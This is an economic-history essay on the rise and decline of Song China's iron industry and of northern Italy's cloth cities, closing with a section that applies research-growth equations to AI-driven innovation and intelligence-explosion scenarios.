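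A blast furnace is a tall shaft that workers fill from the top with iron ore and fuel. Bellows blow air in near the bottom so that the fuel burns hot enough to melt the iron. The workers drain off the molten metal, called pig iron, which they can cast in moulds. Pig iron contains so much carbon that it is too brittle to hammer, so they have to burn most of the carbon out to get wrought iron, which a smith can work into a sword or a hinge.

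A six-metre-tall Song furnace still stands near Handan, in the northern province of Hebei. *Blast Furnaces in Song–Yuan China* (Wagner, 2001) places it in Cizhou prefecture, which together with neighbouring Xingzhou supplied more than 75 per cent of the iron that the state collected by quota in 1078. Both prefectures were a few days' journey north of the capital, Kaifeng.

North China was short of wood by then. Even a well-managed forest yields a limited amount of charcoal each year, which limited how much iron each district could make. Wagner thinks the industry responded to growing demand by expanding in the forested south and turning to coal in the north. After prospectors found coal near the city of Xuzhou in January 1079, the poet Su Shi, who was governor there, wrote a poem about the ironworks that used it, in which he says that the chestnut forests can now breathe easy.

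Physical evidence supports the poem. Many Song iron objects are high in sulphur, which usually comes from coal. Carbon dating is more conclusive. Iron takes up carbon from its fuel, so a pot smelted with charcoal from freshly cut trees should date to roughly when it was made. Three cast-iron objects from the Song and Mongol periods instead gave ages of between 11,540 and 13,840 years. Coal is too old to have any radioactive carbon left, so carbon from coal made the iron look far older than it was. Two Chinese researchers calculated that the furnace had burned seven parts coal to three parts charcoal. Wagner cautions that founders probably remelted the iron before casting it and that carbon from coal could have entered it then, but he thinks it more likely that the big blast furnaces burned coal.

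Coal contains sulphur, and even 0.1 per cent of sulphur makes wrought iron almost unusable. Baking coal into coke drives off the tar but leaves too much of the sulphur. Limestone removes sulphur, but only in a much hotter furnace, which needs a stronger blast of air. In England, Abraham Darby's works could not supply the makers of wrought iron until it installed a Newcomen steam engine to boost its water power. Song ironmasters worked their bellows by hand or with light waterwheels, and Wagner doubts that their furnaces ever got hot enough for limestone to remove the sulphur.

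If Wagner is right, coal-smelted iron could supplement charcoal iron but not replace it. It would have gone into cast goods that tolerate sulphur, such as pots, salt pans, cheap farm tools and coins. Analyses of 39 Song iron coins found at least 0.15 per cent sulphur in every one. Wagner calls his explanation a guess, because nobody has analysed slag from the relevant furnaces. He also gives a counterexample, a nineteenth-century furnace in Hunan that apparently burned raw coal but produced iron that smiths could still turn into wrought iron.

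### Who bought the iron

The state was a very large customer for iron. *Economic restructuring and demographic growth* (Deng and Zheng, 2015) shows that the army grew from 378,000 men in 976 to 1,259,000 in 1048, mostly to guard the northern border against the Khitans and Tanguts. A suit of body armour cost between 17,300 and 38,200 bronze coins, and a sword cost 3,300. The army took 70 to 80 per cent of the government's revenue.

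The mints needed iron too. They issued 210 million iron coins in 1030 and 986 million in 1077, though these coins were legal only in certain regions. The state also put iron into mine water to extract copper. Private demand must have grown as well, because the population more than tripled, from 33 million in 989 to 108 million in 1100. Kaifeng was important to both state and private demand because it was the largest city in the north and the seat of the court that paid the army.

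### From 3,300 tonnes to 125,000 tons

Every cited total for Song iron output draws in some way on the work of the American historian Robert Hartwell. In *Markets, Technology, and the Structure of Enterprise* (1966), he argued that eleventh-century Chinese mining and manufacturing in many respects outdid the "early industrial revolution" that the historian John Nef had found in England around 1600.

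Hartwell first estimated that China produced 75,000 tons of iron in 1078. *A Revolution in the Chinese Iron and Coal Industries* (Hartwell, 1962) gives the calculation in a footnote. The records list two sets of iron receipts, one for an annual quota and one for a "mountain and marsh tax", and the regional figures in the two sets differ greatly. In part of what is now Hunan, for example, the quota brought in a third of a ton and the other tax 203 tons. Hartwell concluded that the state was taxing two separate sectors, regulated ironworks mostly in the north and private ones mostly in the south. He assumed that both taxes were a tenth of output.

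| Step | Tons |
|---|---|
| Quota receipts × 10 | 35,638 |
| Allowance for regulated works with no recorded receipts | 2,166 |
| Mountain and marsh tax receipts × 10 | 36,787 |
| Total taxed output | 74,591 |

He added that untaxed output might have been just as large, since mints, shipyards, army units and counterfeiters ran their own smelters. Doubling the taxed total gives 150,000 tons, the figure that *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2018) attributes to him.

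In his doctoral thesis a year later, Hartwell settled on about 125,000 tons (about 115,000 tonnes). According to Wagner, Hartwell started from quota receipts of about 3,300 tonnes, treated them as a tenth of one sector's output, and scaled the result up to cover the other sectors. That puts the first sector's output at about 33,000 tonnes, so more than two-thirds of the famous figure is for sectors the receipts don't cover.

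Wagner finds the total, which works out to 1.2 kilograms per person per year, credible, but he thinks the method is seriously flawed, as the Japanese historian Yoshida Mitsukuni had argued before him. The estimate depends on what the receipts were. Deng and Zheng say that the state made producers sell it a fifth of their output at fixed prices and also collected taxes. If the 3,300 tonnes were that fifth, the sector made 16,500 tonnes, half as much as Hartwell thought.

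His best evidence for the tenth came from Xuzhou. In 1084 officials expected to get 2,340 tons of iron from its mines and smelters to make coins, whereas the quota receipts for 1078 were only 206 tons, or 9 per cent of that. But Su Shi's poem records that prospectors found Xuzhou's coal between the two dates, so output may have risen sharply, and the 206 tons could have been a much larger share of what the smelters made in 1078.

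Other scholars have reached very different totals. *Demystifying growth and development in North Song China, 960–1127* (Deng 2013) lists Chinese estimates of 10,000 and 70,000 tonnes, and reports that Wagner later judged Hartwell's figures to be "of the right general order of magnitude". Broadberry and colleagues use Liu Sen's estimate of about 13,500 tons, which adds up the iron used in coins and bought by the government. That is better seen as a minimum, since it comes to only about 130 grams a person and leaves out whatever private smelters sold to families for pots and ploughs.

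So nobody can give a reliable total, but there is little doubt that output expanded. The new furnaces, the sudden appearance of coal in the sources and the growth of the army and the coinage all suggest it, and even Liu's low figures show a boom. Estimates of growth, such as the tripling of output per person that Edwards reports, also depend less on the multiplier than totals do, provided that the state took the same share of the iron throughout.

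### How the northern industry lost its market

Hartwell described the collapse in a 1967 article, *A Cycle of Economic Change in Imperial China*, which covers coal and iron in north-east China from 750 to 1350. In his account, the ironworks grew because Kaifeng bought what they made, and they shrank when the city declined. The Jurchens took Kaifeng in early 1127 and carried off the emperor and his father. Later the Yellow River changed course, and the Mongols fought across the same region from 1211, taking Kaifeng in 1233.

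The Jurchen conquest badly damaged the state, which had been the industry's best customer. By Deng and Zheng's figures, the Song paid the Jurchens 50 million taels of silver (roughly 1,900 tonnes, at about 37 grams a tael) in 1126 alone, besides gold and silk. Chinese mines produced about 200,000 taels a year, so that much silver was 250 years of output. This suggests that 50 million taels is what the Jurchens demanded rather than what they received, though the treasury was empty by the end either way.

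Floods had begun earlier, and Deng blames them on a colder, drier climate that stripped the vegetation from much of the north, so that soil washed into the Yellow River and raised its bed until the river broke its banks. In 1108 the river buried the town of Julu, in the iron prefecture of Xingzhou, under several metres of silt, and a flood in the same region in 1117 reportedly killed one million people. Iron is cheap for its weight, so a works that could no longer ship it by water would have lost its distant customers even in peacetime.

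The size and speed of the fall in output are much less clear than this sequence of disasters suggests. Broadberry and colleagues have no Chinese data between 1120 and 1400. Their iron series shows lower output when it resumes under the Ming dynasty, but they attribute this mainly to the state, which for a time made fewer weapons and then minted far fewer coins as China moved to silver. Qiu Jun, a Ming statesman, estimated that his dynasty produced only 10 or 20 per cent as much metal as the previous one. If he meant the Mongol dynasty, much of the fall came more than two centuries after the Jurchen conquest.

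In *The traditional Chinese iron industry and its modern fate* (1997), Wagner judges that China probably had the world's largest and most efficient iron industry until about 1700. The economist Peter Nolan is more cautious in the preface, saying that the trend in output after the tenth or eleventh century is still very uncertain.

### What the furnaces say about the explanations

If conquest ended the boom, output in the north should have dropped soon after 1127 while the south carried on. The industry's location is consistent with this, since Cizhou and Xingzhou were both in the territory that the Jurchens took, and the Song state therefore lost at least three-quarters of its quota iron. But the furnaces there survived the conquest. Wagner describes a works near Anyang, between Cizhou and Kaifeng, where archaeologists have found three large furnaces and believe that iron-making went on from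 the Song to the Ming.

The Jurchens also made iron themselves. In Acheng County in the far north-east, near their first capital, a survey found a very large mine, housing for about 1,000 workers and more than 50 smelting sites from the twelfth century. The furnaces were only two or three metres high, which surprised Wagner because this was a major iron district. The Jurchens do not seem to have copied the Song's big furnaces in their homeland.

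This evidence supports the loss of the market as the cause more than physical destruction. An ironworks with local customers could survive a change of ruler, as the one near Anyang apparently did, but those that depended on orders from Kaifeng and the Song army could not. Settling the question would require a count of northern furnaces by the date each went out of use, and no such count exists. Archaeologists have reported Song and Mongol-era ironworks in seven provinces but have described only a few in any detail.

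On the thin-knowledge view, output should level off. The view can explain a fall only if people also forgot what they knew. Mark Elvin once suggested that they did, and his reason may have been that a famous seventeenth-century technical manual never mentions coke. Wagner disagrees, because Chinese ironworkers were making coke by entirely traditional methods in the early twentieth century and there is no sign that anybody had to reinvent it.

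Mokyr's argument is more plausible for the sulphur problem. Wagner sees a shift from cast to wrought iron in this period, and most of the iron objects in a Mongol-era shipwreck found in the old Cizhou area are wrought. If buyers increasingly wanted wrought iron, and nobody knew how to make it with coal, the coal-fired furnaces would have lost customers even without a war. With a knowledge of chemistry, their owners might have understood what limestone does to sulphur, but they would still have needed a stronger blast. The sulphur problem could have made a sudden loss of demand permanent, though no one has shown that coal-fired works closed because of it.

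Political explanations fit the timing less well. If competition between states protects invention, iron should have done well from 1127 to 1279, when at least two rival states were buying weapons. State control also poorly explains why the decline began, because officials were already taking iron at fixed prices while the industry boomed. It better explains the slow recovery. Broadberry and colleagues find that private producers fully replaced the lost state output only under the Qing, when the government dropped its ban on private production.

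The high-level equilibrium trap is the weakest explanation. It predicts that cheap labour would have pushed ironmasters in crowded regions towards small furnaces that needed many workers. But the small furnaces at Acheng were on a thinly settled frontier, and Wagner dates the general shift towards labour-intensive ironmaking to the eighteenth century and later, when cheap Western iron began to arrive. Scarcity did affect the Song industry, but in the way Lin would expect, with the shortage of wood pushing ironmasters towards a new fuel.

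### Did China stall, reverse or move south?

Iron output is a poor guide to the whole economy because iron was such a small part of it. In Broadberry and colleagues' figures for 1840, iron made up about 0.14 per cent of national output, and an average-sized error in the Song iron figures would change their estimate of total output by only 0.02 per cent. Using Hartwell's tonnage instead of Liu's would therefore barely change estimates of Song incomes.

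They use much the same method as historians of England, but estimate the harvest from farmland and crop yields:

| Year | Income per person (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|
| 980 | 840 |
| 1020 | 997 |
| 1060 | 962 |
| 1090 | 862 |
| 1120 | 833 |
| 1400 | 991 |
| 1500 | 852 |
| 1600 | 859 |
| 1700 | 1,089 |
| 1800 | 654 |

The early gains in average income had disappeared by 1120, before the Jurchens took Kaifeng. Income was already falling in 1078, while iron was booming, because the population was growing faster than farmland and higher yields did not make up the difference. By 1400 income was back at its 1020 level, but only because the population had shrunk, as in Lin's land figures. Total output had fallen sharply. The lasting fall in income came only after 1700.

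None of these changes before 1700 is very certain. The estimated drop between 1020 and 1120 is 16 per cent, and the team's own tests show that an average-sized error in the farmland figures alone would change the estimate of Song output by 14 per cent. The series up to 1700 looks more like a stall with a lot of noise than a reversal.

Deng and Zheng agree that Song China grew, but they doubt that better farming drove the growth. Rice cost nearly six times as much in 1080 as in 970, and about four times as much when priced in silk cloth, whereas plentiful food would have kept prices down. They estimate that China could have fed 60 million people at the end of the tenth century, when it had 33 million. In 1111 it could feed 137 million and had about 108 million, a much thinner margin relative to its population. Yet an official reported in 1069 that half the arable land around the capital went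 unfarmed.

One explanation for the fall in farmland per person is that people found better work than farming. The state needed money for its army and for payments to keep peace with its neighbours, so it minted coins, bought cloth and weapons, set up monopolies in salt, tea and wine, and encouraged overseas trade. This created work in crafts, transport and commerce, and families left the land to do it. On this view, the fall is partly a sign of new opportunities, even though it counts as a loss in the income series.

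The income series is poorly suited to settling the matter because it assumes that textile output grew in step with population and food processing in step with farming, and it holds the urban share of the population constant within each dynasty. If Song families did move from farming into weaving or trade, these assumptions would hide most of the gain. But Deng and Zheng have only indirect evidence that the new work paid better. Taxes and money in circulation rose a great deal, but they would in any state desperate for revenue. If Deng and Zheng are right that the state drove the growth, that growth was also fragile, because it depended on a government that lost its capital and treasury within two years.

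The Jurchen invasion sped up a migration south that had long been under way. In Deng's household counts, the northern region that contained Kaifeng grew by 123 per cent between 980 and 1101, while one thinly settled southern region grew by 318 per cent. The north's share of households fell from 27 to 21 per cent. Deng attributes the shift to the cold, the floods and harvests 10 to 20 per cent smaller than before.

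Iron production could move south as well. Hartwell's 1962 calculation implies that about half of taxed output came from a sector that was mostly southern, so roughly half of the industry could have continued even if every northern furnace had shut down in 1127. Four of the seven provinces with excavated ironworks are in the south. Southern demand also continued, as twelfth-century copper makers were using large amounts of cheap iron. The north probably lost its iron industry, while the country as a whole probably lost a smaller share of its output.

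Incomes in the south between 1127 and 1279 would best show whether the economy merely moved south, but the gap in the income series covers that whole period. Li's population figures for Jiangnan show modest growth, which suggests that the south held up, but they don't measure income.

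## Why the Italian cities declined in the seventeenth century

The Chinese income series has a gap where it would be most useful, but Italy's records are much better. Historians have wages, prices and burials from before, during and after the decline of its northern cities, and can see that cloth output, city populations and incomes fell at different times.

Cloth production declined first. Carlo Cipolla, an Italian economic historian, collected the best-known figures in a 1952 article, *The Decline of Italy*. At the start of the seventeenth century Milan had 60 to 70 woollen firms, which made about 15,000 cloths a year. By 1640 it had 15 firms making about 3,000, and by 1709 a single firm making 100. Venice's woollen output peaked at nearly 29,000 cloths in 1602 and was below 3,000 a century later. Florence's output roughly halved between the 1570s and the early 1600s.

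The cities also shrank relative to the countryside. Alfani (2011), in *Plague in Seventeenth Century Europe and the Decline of Italy*, compares the share of people living in cities of more than 10,000 (in per cent):

| | 1600 | 1700 |
|---|---|---|
| Northern and central Italy | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| Southern Italy | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| Netherlands | 24.3 | 33.6 |
| England and Wales | 5.8 | 13.3 |

The drop looks larger in the north alone. The share of the northern population living in towns of more than 5,000 people fell from 20.4 per cent in 1600 to 16.1 per cent in 1700, according to *Plague and long-term development* (Alfani, 2019), which summarises later research.

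### Incomes fell at other times

Income per person does not follow cloth or cities. Malanima (2011), in *The long decline of a leading economy*, describes a curve for northern and central Italy that bends downwards from the Renaissance to the 1880s, but most of the fall in his figures comes before 1600. After that, income fluctuates without a clear trend. Federico, Nuvolari and colleagues (2025), in *Italy's long-term economic performance*, have since built a new series from almost 100,000 wages and prices. For the same part of Italy they find these changes in income per person:

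| Period | Total change |
|---|---|
| 1328–1410 | +15.1% |
| 1410–1506 | −13.6% |
| 1506–1597 | +2.1% |
| 1597–1689 | +3.9% |
| 1690–1771 | −5.7% |
| 1772–1861 | +12.4% |

Average income in northern Italy fell by a statistically significant amount only between 1410 and 1506, the century of Brunelleschi's dome and Leonardo. It fell then because the population was recovering from the Black Death. The average northern Italian became no poorer in the seventeenth century, when the cloth industry collapsed.

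The two series disagree most about the sixteenth century. Malanima used wages and prices from Florence up to 1605 and from Milan afterwards, and his series stops falling at the same point where he changed cities. Federico and colleagues used records from well over a hundred places. When they compare his figures with theirs for Tuscany and Lombardy alone, much of the gap disappears.

Both series infer income mainly from wages, so they could understate a decline after an epidemic. Plague makes workers scarce and pushes wages up, but landlords and workshop owners may not gain. Suppose wages make up three-quarters of all income and rise by 20 per cent, while rents and profits per person stay the same. Income then rises by 15 per cent, but a series based on wages alone would show a 20 per cent rise. Federico and colleagues say that Italy has no suitable data on rents to correct for this. The income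 figures after 1630 may therefore be too high, though probably not by enough to make a collapse look like a stall.

Northern Italy lost its lead mainly because others moved ahead. The Dutch economy boomed in the sixteenth century, and England overtook Italy during the seventeenth. Northern Italy's population grew from 6.5 million in 1600 to 6.7 million in 1700, while the population rose by a third in the Netherlands and by a fifth in England and Wales. In the terms used for the other cases, the northern Italian economy stalled and its urban woollen industry went into reversal.

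### High costs and northern competitors

Cipolla argued that the cities declined because Italian cloth had become too expensive. He blamed the high prices on guild rules that obliged members to keep making heavy, high-quality cloth by approved methods, on high and badly designed taxes on industry, and on wages that were too high for what workers produced. The English and Dutch sold lighter cloth that wore out sooner but cost much less, and customers preferred it.

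In his 1975 article, *The Unmaking of the Mediterranean Trade Hegemony*, Richard Rapp argued that English and Dutch merchants gained more at first by taking over markets inside the Mediterranean than from Atlantic trade. Historians had often attributed the rise of northern Europe to the Atlantic, because ships could now reach Asia and the Americas without passing through Venetian ports. The English and Dutch copied Italian fabrics and sometimes even put false Venetian marks on them. On this account, Italy lost customers to them in Istanbul, Aleppo and Cairo, and also at home.

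The argument about wages has since come into doubt. Alfani points to estimates by Robert Allen in which seventeenth-century wages were higher in northern Europe than in Italy. If so, high wages cannot explain the difference between Venice and Leiden. But the labour cost of a cloth also depends on how many days it takes to make. A Dutch weaver who earned a fifth more than a Venetian, but made a lighter cloth in half the time, would cost 40 per cent less per cloth. Cipolla's argument can therefore survive Allen's figures, but it then depends less on wages and more on the guild rules that kept Venetians from switching to the lighter product.

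Firms could also escape the guilds by leaving the city. The historian Domenico Sella argued that much production moved to the countryside, where labour was plentiful and guilds had little power, and that this made up for part of the urban losses. The new income series fits his view. Federico and colleagues find that the combined share of industry and services in northern and central Italy did not fall, and was slightly higher in the eighteenth century than in the fourteenth and fifteenth. But the rural workshops made simpler goods, such as silk thread that weavers elsewhere turned into cloth, so Italy lost the most profitable stages of the work even though it kept its industrial workers.

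Southern Italy offers a way to look at the effect of taxes separately from that of plague. Customs registers from Reggio, a port at the mainland's southern tip, record silk shipments for most of the period from 1547 to 1686. The historian Calabria found in *The Seventeenth-Century Crisis Revisited* that shipments peaked at about 104,000 pounds in 1615, stayed fairly high until 1639, and then dropped from about 100,000 pounds to 57,000 in a single year. By 1686 they were down to 18,000. Plague cannot have started the decline, because it did not reach the mainland south until 1656.

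Taxes are a more plausible cause. The Spanish crown, which ruled the south, raised the tax on a pound of silk from 0.5 to 2.2 ducats between 1540 and 1590, and revenue from silk taxes tripled between 1600 and 1638. Shipments from Reggio and from Paola, a smaller port, did not come close to tripling in those years, so the tax on each pound must have risen steeply. But the earlier increase did not stop the late sixteenth-century boom. Calabria blames a combination of taxes, bad harvests, scarce credit and weaker demand from northern Italy, which foreign competition and plague had already damaged.

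### The plague of 1629–30

War brought the plague to northern Italy. In October 1629 French and Spanish armies crossed the Alps to fight over who should inherit the Duchy of Mantua, and their soldiers came from places where people were already dying of it. By the following summer the plague had spread across all of the north except Liguria (the coast around Genoa) and parts of Friuli and Piedmont. It killed 30 to 35 per cent of northern Italians, about two million people. Venice lost 46,500 of its 141,000 inhabitants.

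Guido Alfani, an economic historian at Bocconi University in Milan, thinks this epidemic started Italy's relative decline. Alfani (2013), the published version of his 2011 paper, argues that the number of places infected, which he calls "territorial pervasiveness", mattered more than the number of people who died in each.

To measure it, he collected burial records from 87 northern communities and compared deaths in 1629–30 with a normal level based on the previous five years. He counted a rise of at least half as a crisis, because after losses that large the children born that year would later be too few to replace themselves. Outside Liguria, only one of 19 cities and four of 50 rural communities escaped a crisis. In Liguria, which served as a check on the method, burials rose only around the one town where chroniclers had reported plague.

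In the English county of Devon, by contrast, 43 per cent of parishes had no plague epidemic in the whole century from 1565 to 1666. The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because the English figure counts only outbreaks that at least doubled the number of burials. But the difference is too large for that to explain, and Alfani's estimates of total losses over the century show the same pattern:

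| | Share of population lost to plague |
|---|---|
| Northern Italy | 30–35% |
| Kingdom of Naples | 30–43% |
| Southern Germany | 20–25% |
| Dutch Republic | 15–25% |
| Spain | 18–19% |
| France | 11–14% |
| England and Wales | 8–10% |

Pre-industrial cities needed migrants to grow even in good years. After an urban plague, people from the surrounding villages took the empty houses and jobs. London had four serious epidemics in the seventeenth century and still almost tripled in size, and Amsterdam grew from 54,000 people to about 200,000. In northern Italy the villages had lost as many people as the cities, so few villagers could move to the cities. Venice took 70 to 80 years to regain its earlier population.

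Malanima argues that scarce labour raised the survivors' wages, as it had after the Black Death. Alfani and Marco Percoco reply that scarcity raises wages only if each worker remains as productive as before. Once the plague had killed enough master weavers and dyers, each remaining worker could produce less, so employers had less reason to raise wages. After an epidemic in 1575–77, Venice had replaced its dead craftsmen by recruiting foreign ones over the objections of its guilds, but after 1630 every manufacturing city in the region was looking for the same people. The historian Brian Pullan described Venice's labour shortages as "crippling to industry".

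### Testing whether the cities recovered

Alfani and Percoco (2019), in *Plague and long-term development*, tested the argument with plague death rates from 56 cities. They concluded that the cities hit hardest in 1629–30 moved permanently to a lower growth path. Alfani and Percoco (2014), an earlier version, sets out the method in detail. They measured each city's share of Italy's population at intervals of fifty years and estimated

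$$g_{1650\text{–}1700} = \alpha + \beta\, g_{1600\text{–}1650} + \text{other factors}$$

where *g* is the change in a city's share over the period. Suppose a city's share falls from 2 per cent to 1.5 between 1600 and 1650. If it has fully recovered by 1700, the second change cancels the first and *β* is −1. If the city stays at 1.5 per cent, *β* is 0, and the loss is permanent.

Cities shrink for many reasons, so Alfani and Percoco used only the part of the population change between 1600 and 1650 that the 1630 death rate predicts. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the plague, provided that the death rate was unrelated to anything else that would affect a city later. Mantua is an example of how this condition can fail. It had the highest death rate, 72 per cent, but that figure includes victims of a siege, and a siege damages a city in other ways too.

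In the 2014 version, unlike the 2019 one, only the cities that had also suffered in 1575–77 declined for good. For these twelve cities *β* was −0.54, so by 1700 they had regained about half of what they lost. Alfani and Percoco wrote that the other 23 recovered quickly. Their equation does not support this, because the estimate for those cities was −0.19, with a margin of error wide enough to include both full recovery and no recovery. With so few cities, it is not surprising that the finding changed when they added more.

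Another difficulty is that plague later struck the less affected cities too. The epidemic of 1656–57 devastated Naples, Genoa and much of the south, so a northern city's share of the Italian population would rise even if the city had gained nobody. Alfani and Percoco got similar results in 2014 when they left out the southern cities. That removes most of the problem, but not the effect of Genoa's losses.

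The study also measures population rather than income or output, so a city whose weavers moved to nearby villages would count as damaged even if the region made as much cloth as before. Because it compares Italian cities with each other, it cannot show why Italy as a whole fell behind Holland. It is good evidence that the epidemic left many northern cities smaller for generations, but much weaker evidence that it made northern Italians poorer.

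### Venice's closed oligarchy

Some economists look for the cause in Italian politics. Diego Puga and Daniel Trefler studied Venice in *International Trade and Institutional Change* (2014). Early Venetian trade was unusually open. Under a contract called the *colleganza*, a merchant without capital could sail with the goods on a voyage funded by an investor at home and keep a share of the profit, typically a quarter. Some of these merchants became rich and then demanded a say in government. In 1172 the city created a Great Council, which limited the power of its ruler, the doge.

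From 1297, Venice's richest families closed the Great Council to newcomers, and membership became hereditary. In the following decades, new laws kept ordinary Venetians out of the most profitable long-distance trade. Puga and Trefler traced the change using the names of more than 8,000 council members and surviving trade partnership contracts (*colleganze*), where commoners became rarer after the closure. This is a well-documented example of the process behind Cardwell's law, in which people who have gained from an open economy use their gains to close it.

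The closure of Venice's Great Council came three hundred years too early to explain the city's decline in the seventeenth century. Venice's woollen industry was small around 1500 and grew to its peak in 1602 under the same hereditary council. The closure also can't explain why Milan, which Spain governed, and Florence, which had a grand duke, lost their woollen industries within a few decades of Venice. The oligarchy may have made Venice slower to respond, since noble families were moving their money into land, but many townspeople elsewhere in Italy did the same.

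### Censorship and Italian science

The Catholic Church published its first general Index of Forbidden Books in 1559. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (2023), Francesca Blasutto and David de la Croix estimated how censorship affected Italian scholarship. They gathered the publications of members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750 and noted whose work the Church had banned.

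In their model, scholars choose between safe subjects and risky ones. Censorship takes books away from readers, who learn less as a result, and it makes risky subjects less rewarding, so talented people choose safe ones. In the data, the banned authors were at first considerably better than the rest, but the gap shrank over time, as one would expect if the ablest scholars were giving up risky subjects. This move to safe subjects resembles Chaney's account of Islamic scholars moving into law.

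Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that censorship lowered the average logarithm of publications per scholar by 30 per cent, and that the two channels each account for about half of this. For a scholar with 20 publications, a reduction of that size would mean a fall to about 8, because the natural logarithm would drop from about 3 to 2.1.

The figure comes from comparing the real Italy with a simulated one that had no censorship, so it is only as reliable as the model. The measure of quality may also be biased, because surviving books and modern catalogues favour authors who became famous, and a ban could make an author famous. Some of the early gap between banned and permitted authors may therefore reflect later interest in the Church's victims. France was Catholic too and had censors of its own, yet its science flourished in the seventeenth century, so the strictness of enforcement must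 have mattered more than the religion.

The best-known case is Galileo's. In 1616 the Church suspended Copernicus's book on the motion of the Earth pending corrections. Galileo defended the same theory in his *Dialogue* of 1632, and the following year the Inquisition forced him to renounce it, banned the book and put him under house arrest for life. The trial also frightened people whose work the Church had not banned. René Descartes, then living in the Dutch Republic, heard about it and withheld a finished book in which he claimed that the Earth moves.

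But the trial did not stop Italian physics. Ten years later, in Florence, Torricelli made his discovery about atmospheric pressure, which he described in letters but never published in full. From 1657 to 1667 a Florentine academy experimented carefully on air pressure, heat and the vacuum, but its published report mostly avoided explaining the results. If fear of the Church was part of the reason, then censorship discouraged explanation but not experiment, and explanation is the half of knowledge that Mokyr thinks earlier booms lacked. Weavers in Milan did not need scientific experiments or theories to compete with the English in 1620. Censorship could have mattered more in the eighteenth century, when Italy had to find new industries.

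### What the timing supports

Competition from the north is the only one of these causes that was new when the cloth industry began to shrink. Output was falling in Florence before 1600 and in Venice for much of the quarter-century before the plague of 1630. Florence lost its woollen industry even though the epidemic was mild in Tuscany, killing about 14 per cent of Florentines compared with 33 per cent of Venetians.

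The plague better explains why the northern cities didn't recover. Venice had a serious epidemic in 1575–77, yet its cloth output peaked 25 years later. After that epidemic, it could still draw workers from unharmed villages and sell to customers the English and Dutch had not yet won. By 1630 it could do neither. A city that stops producing for several years while its rivals expand may lose its buyers to them, and Alfani himself stresses that the plague did lasting harm because it came at the worst possible moment for Italian manufacturers.

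Guild rules and taxes were much older than the decline, so they cannot have started it, but they became a disadvantage when cheaper competitors appeared. The oligarchy and the censors had also existed for decades or centuries, and there is less evidence that either had much effect on the cloth trade.

The plague may also have delayed the fall in incomes. If Malanima is right about wages, they would have supported incomes while the cities lost their best industries. The north had regained its earlier population by 1680 or 1690. In the series by Federico and colleagues, income per person in northern and central Italy falls from 1690, but the fall is too small to be certain. The fall is clearer for Italy as a whole, reaching 13 per cent by 1771.

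## Two views of AI-driven research: self-feeding growth or bottlenecks

In Song China and Renaissance Italy, people did all the inventing, so the number of inventors could not grow much faster than the population. In an AI research boom, AI systems would do part of the research, including the research that improves AI itself. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that researchers have already used AI to write code for new AI systems, run experiments on improving them, and find a faster method of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic inside an AI model.

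Researchers disagree about whether an AI-driven boom in innovation would keep itself going. Some expect better AI to do more research, which produces better AI, so that progress speeds up. Others expect progress to slow to the pace of the tasks AI cannot do. Both sides mostly use the same equations but disagree about the values of a few numbers in them.

### Researchers that multiply

The world's research workforce grows by at most 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the research effort of AI systems grows about 25-fold a year. Each year, a given piece of AI work needs about a tenth as much computing as the year before, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running their models, so they can do about 25 times as much AI work.

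Suppose AI systems do the work of 100,000 expert researchers one year, when about ten million people do research worldwide. If their output grew 25-fold each year, they would do the work of 2.5 million researchers the next year and 62.5 million the year after.

Much of this tenfold gain comes from spending, not research, because companies use about 4.5 times as much computing power each year for their largest training runs. Better algorithms contribute about a threefold gain a year. That is still far faster than 4 per cent, but it is the only part of the growth that AI researchers could sustain without more hardware.

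MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fitting a century of normal progress into ten years would take roughly a 600-fold rise in research effort over the decade, because ideas get harder to find. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in total, and technology advances by more than 300 years' worth of normal progress. This argument only requires the number of AI researchers to keep growing, not that AI improve itself.

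Extra researchers also help less if they have to wait for experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Philip Trammell with a less favourable calculation, which assumes that much research consists of experiments that must be done one after another. Ten million times the research effort would then raise yearly technological growth from 1.5 per cent to about 20 per cent, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that their case is no longer clear under this assumption. They reply that plentiful AI labour would design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, and that fields such as mathematics need few experiments.

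### The condition for growth to speed up

Most models of AI research build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of technology, here meaning how efficiently AI turns computing power into research, and let *R* be research effort. Leaving out a constant,

$$\text{improvement in } A \text{ per year} = A^{\phi} R^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, twice as much effort produces only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent φ (phi) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If φ is below one and effort stays the same, the growth rate of *A* falls as technology advances, and it falls faster the larger 1−φ is.

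In earlier societies, *R* depended on how many people could do research. With AI it also depends on *A*, because when AI becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If computing power is fixed and AI does all the research, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and

$$\text{growth rate of } A \;\propto\; A^{\lambda-(1-\phi)}$$

So growth speeds up only if λ exceeds 1−φ. Take λ as 0.6. Each doubling of *A* doubles research effort, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or 1.52. Harder ideas then pull it back down:

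- If 1−φ is 0.5, they divide the growth rate by 1.41, so it rises by about 7 per cent overall.
- If 1−φ is 0.8, they divide it by 1.74, so it falls by about 13 per cent.

These small differences add up. If the first doubling of *A* takes a year in both cases, the later ones take:

| | 1−φ = 0.5 | 1−φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 9 months | 21 months |
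| Tenth doubling | 6 months | 42 months |
| First ten together | 7.5 years | 20 years |

The second case is still a boom, because ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient, but the twentieth doubling would take 14 years. The ratio λ/(1−φ) is 1.2 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. It plays the same role as *r* in Mokyr's feedback loop, the average number of further inventions each invention leads to.

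Most inventions that help researchers have a very low ratio. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier that went on sale in 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including those designing the next photocopier, but its effect on photocopier design was tiny and the loop died out.

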